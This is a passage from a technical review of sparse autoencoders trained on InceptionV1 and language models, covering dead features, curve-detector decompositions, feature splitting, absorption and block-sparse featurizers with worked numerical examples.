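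Resampling puts a feature where the SAE is making errors, but the feature starts as a copy of a single example, which may be unusual. Each round also requires an extra pass over a sample of the data and disturbs a partly settled dictionary. Features replaced late have little time to learn. Still, the method can work well. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when training ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 to compare with their TopK SAEs. They report that their comparison SAEs generally had about as few dead features as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

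Gorton adopted a penalty from Anthropic that leaves the lengths of the feature directions free. She writes in a footnote that this choice "seemed to help avoid dead neurons", meaning SAE features that never fire. It adds almost no computation, but the benefit is only her impression, since she gives no count of dead features with and without it.

Other studies don't isolate the effect either. When Gao and colleagues adopted the same penalty for their comparison SAEs on GPT-4, they also replaced resampling with a gradual increase in the L1 coefficient over the first 5% of training. This gives features time to become useful before the coefficient reaches its full value, so it could keep them from dying by itself.

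Another precaution is to start each encoder row parallel to its feature's direction, dᵢ. If both are random, they are nearly perpendicular, and the feature fires on inputs that dᵢ does little to reconstruct. Early in training the reconstruction is close to zero, so adding a small amount ε of dᵢ changes the squared error on an input x by about −2ε dᵢ·x. With random weights and data centred on zero, dᵢ·x is negative about half the time when the feature fires, and firing then increases the error. With parallel weights and zero bias, the feature fires only when dᵢ·x is positive, so firing reduces the error.

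The matching start that Gao and colleagues use has this effect. It adds no cost during training, and it substantially improved their reconstructions.

Bozoukov ties the weights permanently, an approach he credits to their work. This halves the number of matrix weights in mixed4a from 8.4 million to 4.2 million, but it causes the errors between overlapping directions described earlier. Tying also can't revive a dead feature, because the shared weights get a gradient only when the feature fires and Bozoukov's loss contains only the squared error. A dead feature in his SAEs could return only if the features that outranked it changed.

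### Learning from the leftover error

The auxiliary loss does give dead features a gradient. Gao and colleagues compute it alongside the main loss:

1. Flag every feature that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Reconstruct the input with the living features as usual, and take the error e = x − x̂.
3. Among the flagged features, select those with the largest values before TopK, typically 512 of them.
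4. Decode these values with the ordinary decoder to get ê, an estimate of the error.
5. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, multiplied by a small weight, typically 1/32.

Suppose the living features leave an error of (0, 1), and a dead feature with direction (0, 1) has a value of 0.2, too small to enter the top k. Its estimate of the error, ê, is (0, 0.2), so the auxiliary loss is 0.8² = 0.64. The slope of this loss with respect to the feature's value is −1.6, so training raises the value. If this happens on enough inputs, the feature will enter the top k. The output x̂ that the SAE would pass on to the network doesn't include ê.

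The extra calculation added about 10% to the computation needed for training. At large scale the auxiliary loss very occasionally produced an invalid number, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing. They suggest setting the number of dead features selected to a power of two near half the number of channels, which would be 256 for mixed4a, and report that training isn't very sensitive to this number or to the weight on the auxiliary loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the method to a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

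The main weakness of a loss applied only to dead features is that it doesn't act on a feature until that feature has gone the whole window without firing. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore applies a similar loss to features that are underused but not yet dead.

It is also unclear why such methods work when they do. "Ghost grads", Anthropic's forerunner of the auxiliary loss, helped a lot with one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they did not understand well when it helped, and that fixing a bug in their code had made the training loss worse.

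### Measured rates

The highest published rates come from very large dictionaries for language models. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in GPT-2 SAEs with about 2 million features when they took no steps to prevent it. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and used the auxiliary loss, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

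The 90% figure comes from TopK SAEs with k = 32, although Bozoukov presents it as a weakness of ordinary SAEs and a reason to use TopK. The ReLU SAEs in the same paper had few dead features. TopK doesn't prevent dead features without the other precautions.

The 90% figure is also a poor guide to InceptionV1 because the dictionaries differ greatly in size. In a TopK SAE with m features, the average feature fires on a fraction k/m of the data. For k = 32 and 2 million features, that is about one vector in 65,000. For Bozoukov's SAEs, it is between one in 256 and one in 416. His features are updated far more often during training, so the share that died was probably much lower. Bozoukov doesn't report that share, and Gorton doesn't report one for the early layers.

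Other convolutional studies don't report how many features died either. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give only their settings. They trained TopK SAEs on ResNet18 with an auxiliary loss that used 512 dead features and had a weight of 1. That weight is 32 times the one Gao and colleagues typically use, but Gao and colleagues also rescale the auxiliary loss for each vector, so the two weights aren't directly comparable.

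In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet50, but they compared dead features on DINOv2, an image transformer. They proposed an SAE that builds each direction from averages of real activation vectors, with a small correction, so that repeated training runs give similar dictionaries. It scored 0.02 for dead features, while standard L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.00. If the scores are fractions, about 40 of the new SAE's 2,000 features were dead.

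These results don't carry over easily to InceptionV1. The DINOv2 dictionaries were 90% sparse, which would leave about 200 of the 2,000 features active at a time. The average feature would then fire on a tenth of the data, about 25 to 40 times as often as in Bozoukov's SAEs. Having few dead features also doesn't guarantee a reliable dictionary. When Fel and colleagues matched the directions from repeated runs, the average similarity was 0.54 for the TopK SAE, which had no dead features, and 0.93 for the new SAE.

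### Bad training or too large a dictionary?

A dead feature could mean that training failed to use a dictionary entry that would have been useful. It could also mean that the layer has too little structure to fill the whole dictionary, in which case adding precautions against dead features would only create unnecessary features.

Most of the evidence from language models suggests that bad training causes dead features. Gao and colleagues found that dead features made reconstruction substantially worse, which wouldn't happen if those dictionary entries had been superfluous. Better starting weights and the auxiliary loss also brought most features into use without shrinking the dictionary. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), an auxiliary loss likewise prevented the growth in dead features that occurred without it.

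*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data. Even with an auxiliary loss, dead features became more common when only about 15 features were active at a time. Most of these still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as live within the window used. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled in poor local minima, where only a larger change to the weights would lower the loss.

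An SAE can nearly always lower its error by giving separate features to finer variations of the same thing, so spare dictionary entries tend to become useful if they get a gradient. A surplus of entries is therefore a weaker explanation for dead features than it first appears, and the number of features that fire is a poor estimate of how many properties a layer represents.

Because of the L1 penalty, a feature may be dead even after perfect training. The shrinkage calculation implies that if a feature's strength never exceeds λ/2, the loss is lowest when it never fires. Lowering λ alone could revive such a feature.

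One could test which explanation applies to InceptionV1 by training two SAEs on the same layer, one with an auxiliary loss that revives dead features and one without, and comparing them at equal L0. If the revived features lowered the error on new photographs, the original training had wasted them; if the error stayed the same, the smaller set of active features was probably enough. Until someone runs such a test, a missing feature is weak evidence about the network. An SAE might lack a detector for curves at some orientation because mixed3b doesn't represent them separately, or because the feature that would have detected them stopped firing early in training.

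## What features add to the neurons in the early layers

Curves are useful for comparing an SAE's features with neurons because researchers on the Circuits project had already spent months studying InceptionV1's curve neurons. Ten neurons in mixed3b each respond to curves facing a particular direction, but together they cover some directions poorly. Gorton trained an SAE on the branch containing these neurons and found features for several of those directions. She also found features that seem to separate the mixed meanings of other early-layer neurons, though the evidence for these is weaker.

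### The curve neurons of mixed3b

According to Olah and colleagues, these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. They fire slightly more when short lines meet the curve at right angles, and they also fire more when its two sides differ in colour. The orientation of a curve runs through a full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn.

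Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond to synthesised images, photographs, artificial curves and rotated photographs. The other three concern the weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how the network builds its curve neurons from lines and edges.

The evidence from photographs is most detailed for mixed3b/n/379, which fires at about 11% of positions, usually weakly. Without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired, one researcher sorted more than 800 images by eye into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve of the right kind. Weak firings were far more common, and the images that produced them were much more mixed.

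The researchers then weighted each firing by its strength, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. At least some of it was labelling error, since a closer look revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. But the photographs alone can't rule out a second, weaker meaning.

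Photographs also don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the researchers drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. These simple drawings excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Tight curves excited the neurons over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did, which makes sense because a tighter curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles also excited the neurons, but less than rounded shapes did, and straight edges at the right orientation produced a partial response.

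The experiments also exposed a weakness in the neurons. Tiny changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

Standard deviations need care here because these activations don't follow a bell curve. If a neuron is silent at 89% of positions and its remaining activations follow an exponential distribution, which is roughly true of mixed3b/n/379, an activation 5 standard deviations above the average would occur at about 1 position in 100, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve. The artificial curves are still extreme under this distribution, since an activation 24 standard deviations above the average would occur at about 2 positions in a million.

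### Reading a radial tuning plot

A radial tuning plot shows a family of detectors at once. The angle around the circle is the orientation of the artificial curve, and the distance from the centre is the detector's activation. A detector that responds to a narrow range of orientations appears as a petal pointing in its preferred direction, and one with two preferred orientations appears as two petals. If no petal reaches far out at some angle, the family has a gap there.

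Suppose each detector's response is 1 at its preferred orientation and falls steadily to zero 45 degrees away. One neuron's response peaks at 36 degrees and the next one's at 108 degrees, with no neuron between them. The last column shows an SAE feature that peaks at 72 degrees.

| Orientation of the curve | Neuron at 36° | Neuron at 108° | Feature at 72° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36° | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
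| 54° | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 72° | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 108° | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each of the two neurons gives only a fifth of its full response to a curve at 72 degrees. A badly formed curve or a straight edge can also produce a weak response, so if a later layer used only these two neurons, a perfect curve at 72 degrees would be hard to distinguish from an imperfect one at a nearby angle.

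The real plot for the curve neurons in mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which are hard to reconcile with the claim by Olah and colleagues that the neurons jointly cover every orientation. The Circuits researchers noticed the gaps and partly explained them by pointing to the layer's "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

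Gorton's plots show the responses of both neurons and features in standard deviations, which puts them on a common scale but makes petal lengths hard to compare. A detector that rarely fires has a small standard deviation, so its strong responses look larger. For example, if two detectors have positive activations with the same exponential shape, and one fires at 11% of positions and the other at 1%, a response of five times the average positive activation is about 11 standard deviations for the first and about 35 for the second. SAE features tend to fire rarely, so a long petal doesn't show that a feature is a better curve detector than a neuron. The direction and width of the petals are safer to compare.

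### Curve features in the gaps

Gorton trained her mixed3b SAE only on the 5x5 branch. *Branch Specialization* had found all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons there, including the double curves, circles and spirals, even though the branch has only a fifth of the layer's channels. The probability of this happening at random is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The SAE's input therefore included all the curve neurons, but not any part of a curve feature that lay in another branch. If the layer's channels are numbered in the order 1x1, 3x3, 5x5 and pooling, the 5x5 branch covers neurons 320 to 415, which include every mixed3b neuron discussed here.

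She then tested the SAE's features on artificial curves of varying orientation and radius, as the Circuits researchers had done with the neurons. Some closely matched known curve neurons. This is reassuring because the SAE had no information about which neurons people had found meaningful. If it had broken the best-understood neurons in the network into unrelated pieces, we would have little reason to trust its other features.

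Other features responded to orientations that no curve neuron covered, filling several gaps in the radial plot. Gorton shows only a subset of the new curve detectors.

Because a feature combines many neurons, it can detect something that no single neuron detects. Suppose a double-curve neuron fires with strength 1 for curves at 72 degrees and at 252 degrees, and an ordinary curve neuron fires with strength 1 only at 252 degrees. An encoder row with a weight of 1 on the first neuron and −1 on the second gives 1 for a curve at 72 degrees and 0 for one at 252 degrees. The two neurons together contain this information, but researchers examining each one separately would miss it. Gorton's missing detectors may have been hidden in double-curve neurons in this way, which would fit the Circuits researchers' explanation of the gaps.

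*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) also reports that InceptionV1's curve neurons leave gaps in the orientations they cover and that SAE features fill most of these gaps, although it argues that all the curve features belong to a single structure. It describes the features as coming from a TopK SAE, whereas Gorton used an L1 penalty. If Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained a new SAE, this is a small replication with a different method.

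The tuning plots are good evidence that the activations of the 5x5 branch distinguish curves in the gaps from other curves, but weaker evidence that the SAE found something special. Since 30 of the branch's 96 channels are curve-related neurons, even a random mixture of channels might prefer some orientation. A useful control would be to plot random mixtures in the same way and check whether their petals are as narrow and clean as the features'.

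### Taking a double-curve neuron apart

The double-curve neuron mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. An obvious suspicion is that the layer has two curve features and that both use this neuron. An SAE offers a way to check, since its decoder rebuilds each neuron's activation as a sum of contributions from features. For neuron j, the reconstruction is:

x̂ⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢⱼ

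Here dᵢⱼ is the entry for neuron j in the direction of feature i, and bⱼ is the entry for neuron j in the decoder's constant vector. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its entry for the neuron is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the neuron's reconstructed activation. For a given activation, the features with the largest entries can add the most to the neuron, though a feature that is rarely active will contribute little overall.

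Gorton found that the neuron mixed3b/n/359, a double-curve detector, decomposes mainly into three features. Two are monosemantic curve detectors, which she calls the left and right curves. The third is also a double-curve detector, so the SAE only partly separated the two curves.

She suspected that this leftover was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with higher L1 coefficients and looked for the corresponding features in each. As the coefficient increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the left and right curve features rose.

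The fall means little by itself, because a higher L1 coefficient shrinks activations anyway. The increase in the left and right features is more informative, because shrinkage would have lowered their activations too.

A small example shows why the penalty would have this effect. Suppose a left curve produces the activation vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a right curve produces (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the first number is the activation of the double-curve neuron. Both vectors have length 1, so the SAE can reconstruct the left curve with one dedicated feature that fires at 1, for a penalty of λ. It can reconstruct the curve equally accurately by combining a double-curve feature along (1, 0, 0), firing at 0.6, with a second feature along (0, 1, 0), firing at 0.8, but the penalty is then 1.4λ.

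Any positive coefficient therefore favours the dedicated features. But if the coefficient is very small, the saving of 0.4λ is also small, and training may end before the SAE has moved away from the shared double-curve feature. Raising the coefficient strengthens the pressure towards dedicated features, which would produce the changes Gorton saw.

Her result is also evidence against the idea that the leftover feature represents both curves appearing together. In the example, the sum of the two curves is (1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Reconstructing it from the left and right features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a single feature for the pair would reduce the penalty to about 1.65λ. Raising λ should therefore have favored a feature for the pair, but the double-curve feature became weaker.

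The test can't establish that InceptionV1 itself treats the two curves as separate features. The network might use "a curve at either of these orientations" as one property, along with two finer properties that tell the orientations apart. The activation vectors could then be exactly the same as in the example, and the penalty would still favour a left feature and a right feature. The SAE is trained to describe the activations with as little penalty as possible, and the test shows how that description changes when the penalty on activation increases. Finding out which description matches the network's own computation would require examining what later layers do with the curves.

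A maximum activation depends on a single extreme input, so it doesn't show how often the double-curve feature fired or how much of the neuron's ordinary activity it explained. The comparison also involves only three SAEs, and matching features across them takes some judgement. Gorton reports that the double-curve feature became smaller, but not that it disappeared.

Even so, this is the most informative of her decompositions, because she guessed why the SAE had gone wrong and then changed the training to test that guess. It also raises a practical problem for anyone using SAEs, because if the L1 coefficient affects whether a double-curve feature appears, a list of features from one SAE partly reflects the coefficient used to train it.

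### Brightness gradients, boundaries and fur

Gorton's evidence for her other decompositions is mainly visual. For each of the five early layers, she shows one SAE feature beside the most similar neuron, with a feature visualisation and dataset examples for both.

In conv2d1, the feature is conv2d1/f/196, which responds to brightness gradients, meaning patches that grow gradually lighter in one direction. The neuron most involved in representing it is conv2d1/n/44, which the Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise. Gorton's SAE decomposes that neuron into several kinds of feature:

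- brightness gradients of various orientations
- colour contrast
- complex Gabor filters, which respond to an edge of a particular orientation whichever side is darker and largely regardless of its exact position.

This would explain why the neuron was hard to label. Its dataset examples would mix soft shading, colour borders and sharp edges, so a researcher would not find a single subject in them.

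The number of features a neuron splits into isn't evidence that it is polysemantic. The conv2d1 SAE has 256 features for 64 neurons, so there would be an average of four features per neuron even if each feature relied heavily on only one neuron. The relevant test is whether each feature makes more sense than the neuron did. Gorton judges that conv2d1/f/196 is relatively monosemantic and that conv2d1/n/44 appears quite polysemantic.

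The neuron might still have a single, vague meaning, because shading, colour borders and edges are all differences between one side of a patch and the other. This explanation is harder to dismiss here than for the neuron that responds to cats and cars, because simple contrasts have more in common than cats and cars do.

The neuron mixed3b/n/376 detects boundaries between objects, but responds more strongly when one side is fur. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector, mixed3b/f/95, and a detector for furry boundaries in the same orientation. The gain is mostly in precision, since the neuron was already fairly easy to describe.

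The separation could still be useful for studying circuits. If a later neuron detects dogs, a strong weight from mixed3b/n/376 might mean that the dog detector uses fur, the outline of an object, or both. With separate features, a researcher could compare those possibilities. But we can't tell from the labels whether the general boundary feature also fires on furry boundaries or only the other feature does. If only the other feature does, "general boundary" would be a misleading name.

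### Why the strongest examples are not enough

All these labels depend on which images a researcher looks at. Gorton sampled from all ten activation intervals to avoid what Bolukbasi and others called an "interpretability illusion" in their 2021 work on the language model BERT.

The activations of mixed3b/n/379 show how little of a neuron's activity the top examples represent. Its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution. If a feature follows the same distribution and its maximum is ten times its average positive activation, its activity divides up like this:

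| Part of the activation range | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 63% | 26% |
| Second tenth | 23% | 33% |
| Third tenth | 9% | 21% |
| Fourth and fifth tenths | 4% | 16% |
| Upper half | 0.7% | 4% |

Examples from the upper half alone would leave out more than 99% of the firings and 96% of the total activation. Random sampling from all the firings would draw nearly two thirds of the examples from the weakest interval. Sampling each interval separately shows weak, moderate and strong responses side by side.

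The resulting set of pictures doesn't show how common each response is. With equal numbers from each interval, half the pictures come from the upper half of the range, which contains less than 1% of the firings in this example. A feature could look clean in most of its pictures even if most of its activity is a response to something unclear. The Circuits researchers dealt with this for mixed3b/n/379 by weighting their labels by activation, which gave the figure of 55%. Gorton doesn't give a similar figure for her features.

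### How general the results are

Gorton presented the work at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. She calls it "a very early report" and describes the results as examples. She thinks they reflect a general trend, but doesn't try to show this systematically.

The five dictionaries have 2,944 features in total. Gorton compares five features, or about 0.2%, with their most similar neurons. She chose which features to show and judged their interpretability herself, and she doesn't count how many of the 2,944 she found interpretable. These examples could have come from a dictionary in which 90% of the features were interpretable or only 5%. Similarly, three successful decompositions don't show how many of the 1,056 neurons in these layers an SAE can usefully decompose.

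The evidence for the curve features depends less on Gorton's judgement, because anyone with the SAE can draw the same curves and measure the responses. A shortage of good features elsewhere in the dictionary wouldn't change those measurements. But tests with artificial curves can't show whether a feature also fires on anything else. Gorton mainly uses feature visualisation, dataset examples and synthetic images, which correspond to three of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues made for the curve neurons. Rotating photographs until one feature stops firing and its neighbour starts would add a fourth and test whether the features respond to real curves in the same way as the neurons.

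## When one concept is divided among many features

Gorton's SAE has separate features for curves at different orientations, but a larger dictionary might have divided the same curves among twice as many features, each covering a narrower range of orientations. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) say it occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. In a language model, for example, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry.

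Feature splitting is easy to confuse with neuron decomposition because both produce several features in place of one unit. Neuron decomposition separates unrelated meanings that share a neuron, such as the cat faces and car fronts of mixed4e/n/55, while feature splitting divides what may be a single concept. The double-curve neuron mixed3b/n/359 could be a case of both. Its left and right curve features separate two orientations that shared a neuron, but they may also be parts of one concept, the orientation of a curve.

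### Dividing a circle

Orientation is a useful test case because it varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn. A layer can represent it most simply as a circle in two dimensions, where a curve at orientation θ produces the activation vector (cos θ, sin θ).

Suppose an SAE has m features with directions evenly spaced around this circle, and only one of them may fire at a time. If a curve lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The angle φ is never larger than a = π/m. Averaged over all orientations, the error is:

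E = ½ − sin(2a)/(4a)

Every vector on the circle has length 1, so E is also the share of the variance that the SAE fails to explain.

| Features | Largest angle to a direction | Error with one feature active | Average L1 penalty with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 18% | 1.27λ |
| 8 | 22.5° | 5% | 1.05λ |
| 16 | 11.25° | 1.3% | 1.01λ |
| 32 | 5.6° | 0.3% | 1.003λ |

Each doubling of the number of curve features cuts the error to about a quarter. A researcher who chooses the dictionary with the lowest error will therefore always prefer more curve features, even though every row of the table describes the same circle. A single two-dimensional unit would represent that circle with no error.

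The last column is for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which can have more than one active feature. Two neighbouring features can exactly rebuild any orientation between them, so even four features are enough to remove the error. But their two activations add up to more than the length of the vector they rebuild. The average total is tan(a)/a, so the penalty is 1.27λ with four features and approaches λ as their number grows. Splitting can therefore reduce the penalty by at most 0.27λ. With eight or more features, a real SAE's encoder can only approximate the required activations, so the reduction would be a little smaller.

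Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as they added features, and it could take dozens of features to level off.

Dictionary size limits how many features are available for splitting, and the L1 coefficient determines how much splitting lowers the loss. Doubling the coefficient doubles this reduction, so a high coefficient favours narrow features that fire one at a time. That fits Gorton's finding that her double-curve feature weakened as she raised the coefficient. But nobody seems to have counted the curve features in InceptionV1 SAEs of different sizes, which would be the most direct test.

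The number of active features has a less straightforward effect in a TopK SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial data made by adding up points from known manifolds. A manifold here is a smooth shape with few dimensions of its own, such as a circle or a sphere. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it.

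Capture worked best when about four features were active. With fewer, the manifold shattered, and unrelated groups of features represented its pieces. With more, many redundant features fired at each point, some covering a wide stretch of the manifold and others a narrow one. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, and they also found it in SAEs trained on a language model. These results are a reason to expect splitting in InceptionV1, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network.

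### The cost to rarer concepts

Splitting matters more because dictionary entries are limited. Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation at 10% of positions, close to the 11% at which mixed3b/n/379 fires. Going from 8 to 16 curve features lowers the error at those positions from 5% to 1.3%. Averaged over all positions, the error falls by 0.0037, or about 0.00046 for each added feature. A feature for a separate concept of the same strength that appears at one position in 5,000 would lower the error by only 0.0002. Splitting the curves again would therefore reduce the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimise more than representing the rare concept would.

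Michaud and colleagues turned this trade-off into a general model. If concept i appears with frequency pᵢ and the loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ features, the best dictionary minimises Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ) for a fixed total number of features. When every concept needs exactly one feature, the SAE represents concepts in order of frequency. But if the most common concept is a manifold on which the loss falls slowly with each added feature, the SAE can use many of its features on that manifold and represent far fewer concepts. In one simulation of this case, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

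They don't claim that real SAEs behave this badly. Their strongest evidence against this comes from tests where the artificial concepts varied in strength as well as in position on the manifold. In those tests, the SAEs stopped gaining from extra features at about two per dimension, which would be four for a circle.

A likely reason is that a feature's bias sets a fixed threshold. Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 has a bias of −0.924, so it fires only within 22.5 degrees of its preferred orientation when the input has strength 1. At strength 2 it fires within 62.5 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it doesn't fire at all. An SAE can't easily divide a circle into narrow slices if the slices change width with the strength of the input. Curves in photographs vary in strength, so this should limit splitting in InceptionV1 as well.

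The one measurement on InceptionV1 is ambiguous. Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 7,680 features on all of mixed3b and compared each feature's direction with that of its nearest neighbour. A meaningful fraction had a neighbour pointing almost the same way. Fine splitting would produce this result, since neighbours among 32 evenly spaced directions on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

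But the features could also be plain duplicates. The L1 penalty does little to prevent duplication, because two identical features firing at 0.5 incur the same penalty as one firing at 1. Testing the SAE on artificial curves at many orientations could distinguish these cases. Duplicates would respond to the same curves, while features that cover different ranges of orientations would peak at slightly different angles. One member of each pair could also be dead, as Michaud and colleagues found when they examined the closest pairs in one language-model SAE.

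### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Many concepts form hierarchies. A husky is a dog, and a furry boundary is a boundary. Chanin and colleagues argue that hierarchies cause a more misleading kind of splitting, which they call absorption. The general feature stops firing on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature fires instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this division. If the direction for "boundary" is (1, 0) and the direction for "fur along a boundary" is (0, 1), a furry boundary produces (1, 1). Two separate features would both fire at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (1, 1) can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Using the combined feature for furry boundaries and leaving the general boundary feature inactive on them therefore lowers the penalty. Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly,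 so the reconstruction error does not reveal the division.

Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment with four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could appear only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature with this gap. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. In one of them, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S failed to fire on "short", because a feature for that word had absorbed the information. Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't solve the problem.

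Nobody seems to have published a measurement of absorption in a convolutional network. The mechanism doesn't depend on text, though, and ImageNet has many hierarchies where it could occur, such as dogs and their breeds. Gorton's general boundary detector, mixed3b/f/95, would be a good feature to test. If it doesn't activate on clear boundaries with fur on one side, the separate feature for furry boundaries has probably absorbed them.

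They consider ordinary splitting less of a problem because the parts are still easy to identify. They detect it by training a classifier for a concept on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. A jump in performance means the added feature covers part of the concept that the others missed. In one SAE, a classifier for words starting with L improved sharply when it used two features, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. A classifier for curves at any orientation would presumably keep improving until it had a feature for each range of orientations.

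### Giving a concept several dimensions

If splitting happens because each feature has only one direction, a natural remedy is to allow several. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues do this with block-sparse featurizers, which group the dictionary's directions into equal-sized blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of active directions. All the directions in a block are available together.

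The version they used on InceptionV1 works as follows:

1. Each block has b directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The featurizer takes the inner product of the activation vector with each direction and multiplies the results by a scaling factor that all blocks share. This gives the block a list of b numbers.
2. It computes the norm of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares.
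3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all the others to zero.
4. It multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation vector.

Suppose one block has values (3, 4), another has (4.5, 1), and only one block can stay active. The first stays active because its norm is larger (5 versus about 4.6), even though the second contains the largest single value. The norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the individual values indicate which version of it is present.

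There is no ReLU, so the values can be negative, and two directions can cover a whole plane instead of the quarter they would cover with only positive values. A two-dimensional block can therefore represent the whole circle of orientations without error, using the values (cos θ, sin θ), whose norm is always 1.

An ordinary SAE can also represent the circle without error if it has four features and two can be active at once. Both methods then use two numbers for each curve, but the block needs less information to specify which dictionary entries are active. Choosing 32 active features out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits, while choosing 16 active pairs out of 4,096 takes about 148, although both supply 32 numbers.

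Fel and colleagues measured the total length of this kind of description for activations from the image transformer DINOv3, including the remaining error and the dictionary itself. The version with perpendicular directions gave the shortest description with two to four dimensions per block. Another version, with separate encoder and decoder weights, did best with one to three, and a one-dimensional block is close to an ordinary SAE feature. They didn't report this measurement for InceptionV1.

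They also tested the method on artificial data built from 128 known concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the concepts were single directions, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of four concepts. For each concept, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the concept's variance that block could reconstruct. The three versions of the featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with perfect knowledge of which concepts were present. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

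The comparison favours blocks in two ways. The data came from the same model of representation that block-sparse featurizers assume, so the test can't show that real networks fit that model. The scoring also allowed the SAE only as many features per concept as the concept had dimensions. If 16 features divide a circle, any two cover only a small part of it, so the SAE would score badly even if all 16 together rebuilt the circle well. Fel, Kowal and Byun accept in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs fragment the shapes more than they lose them. The test shows that blocks keep each concept in one place, which is useful, but the SAE's low score doesn't mean the information is gone.

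### One block for all of InceptionV1's curves

Fel and colleagues returned to InceptionV1's curve detectors because researchers already knew a lot about them. They trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and showed the network artificial curves at orientations covering the full circle. Each neuron and SAE feature responded to a limited range of orientations. One block stayed active throughout, and its values changed smoothly as the curve turned. Fel and colleagues conclude that the separate curve features are "an artifact of the featurizer" and that the network has a single curve manifold.

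To see how the block would use extra dimensions, they gave it far more than a circle needs. As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the reconstruction traces a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of simpler motions called Fourier modes, or harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once in a full turn and gives every orientation a different value. The second goes round twice, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

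The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's contribution. For a plain circle, the first harmonic would have accounted for all of it. InceptionV1's representation of curves is therefore more complicated than the two-dimensional circle in the earlier calculation.

This may help explain why Gorton found so many curve features despite the limit that Michaud and colleagues observed. Each harmonic needs two dimensions, so three harmonics need six. If an SAE uses about two features per dimension, it would have around 12 curve features, compared with four for a plain circle. This estimate is rough because the limit comes from artificial spheres and circles.

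The higher harmonics could also help the network by letting later layers respond to a much narrower range of curves. If a later neuron received only the first harmonic, its response would vary with orientation as a cosine, which falls to half its peak 60 degrees away. With equal weights on the first three harmonics, the response falls to half after about 29 degrees.

Since harmonics can describe any closed loop, including a random one, Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could have produced the same result. They kept the first harmonic of the curve response, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed this input through the same block. The second and third harmonics each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real response.

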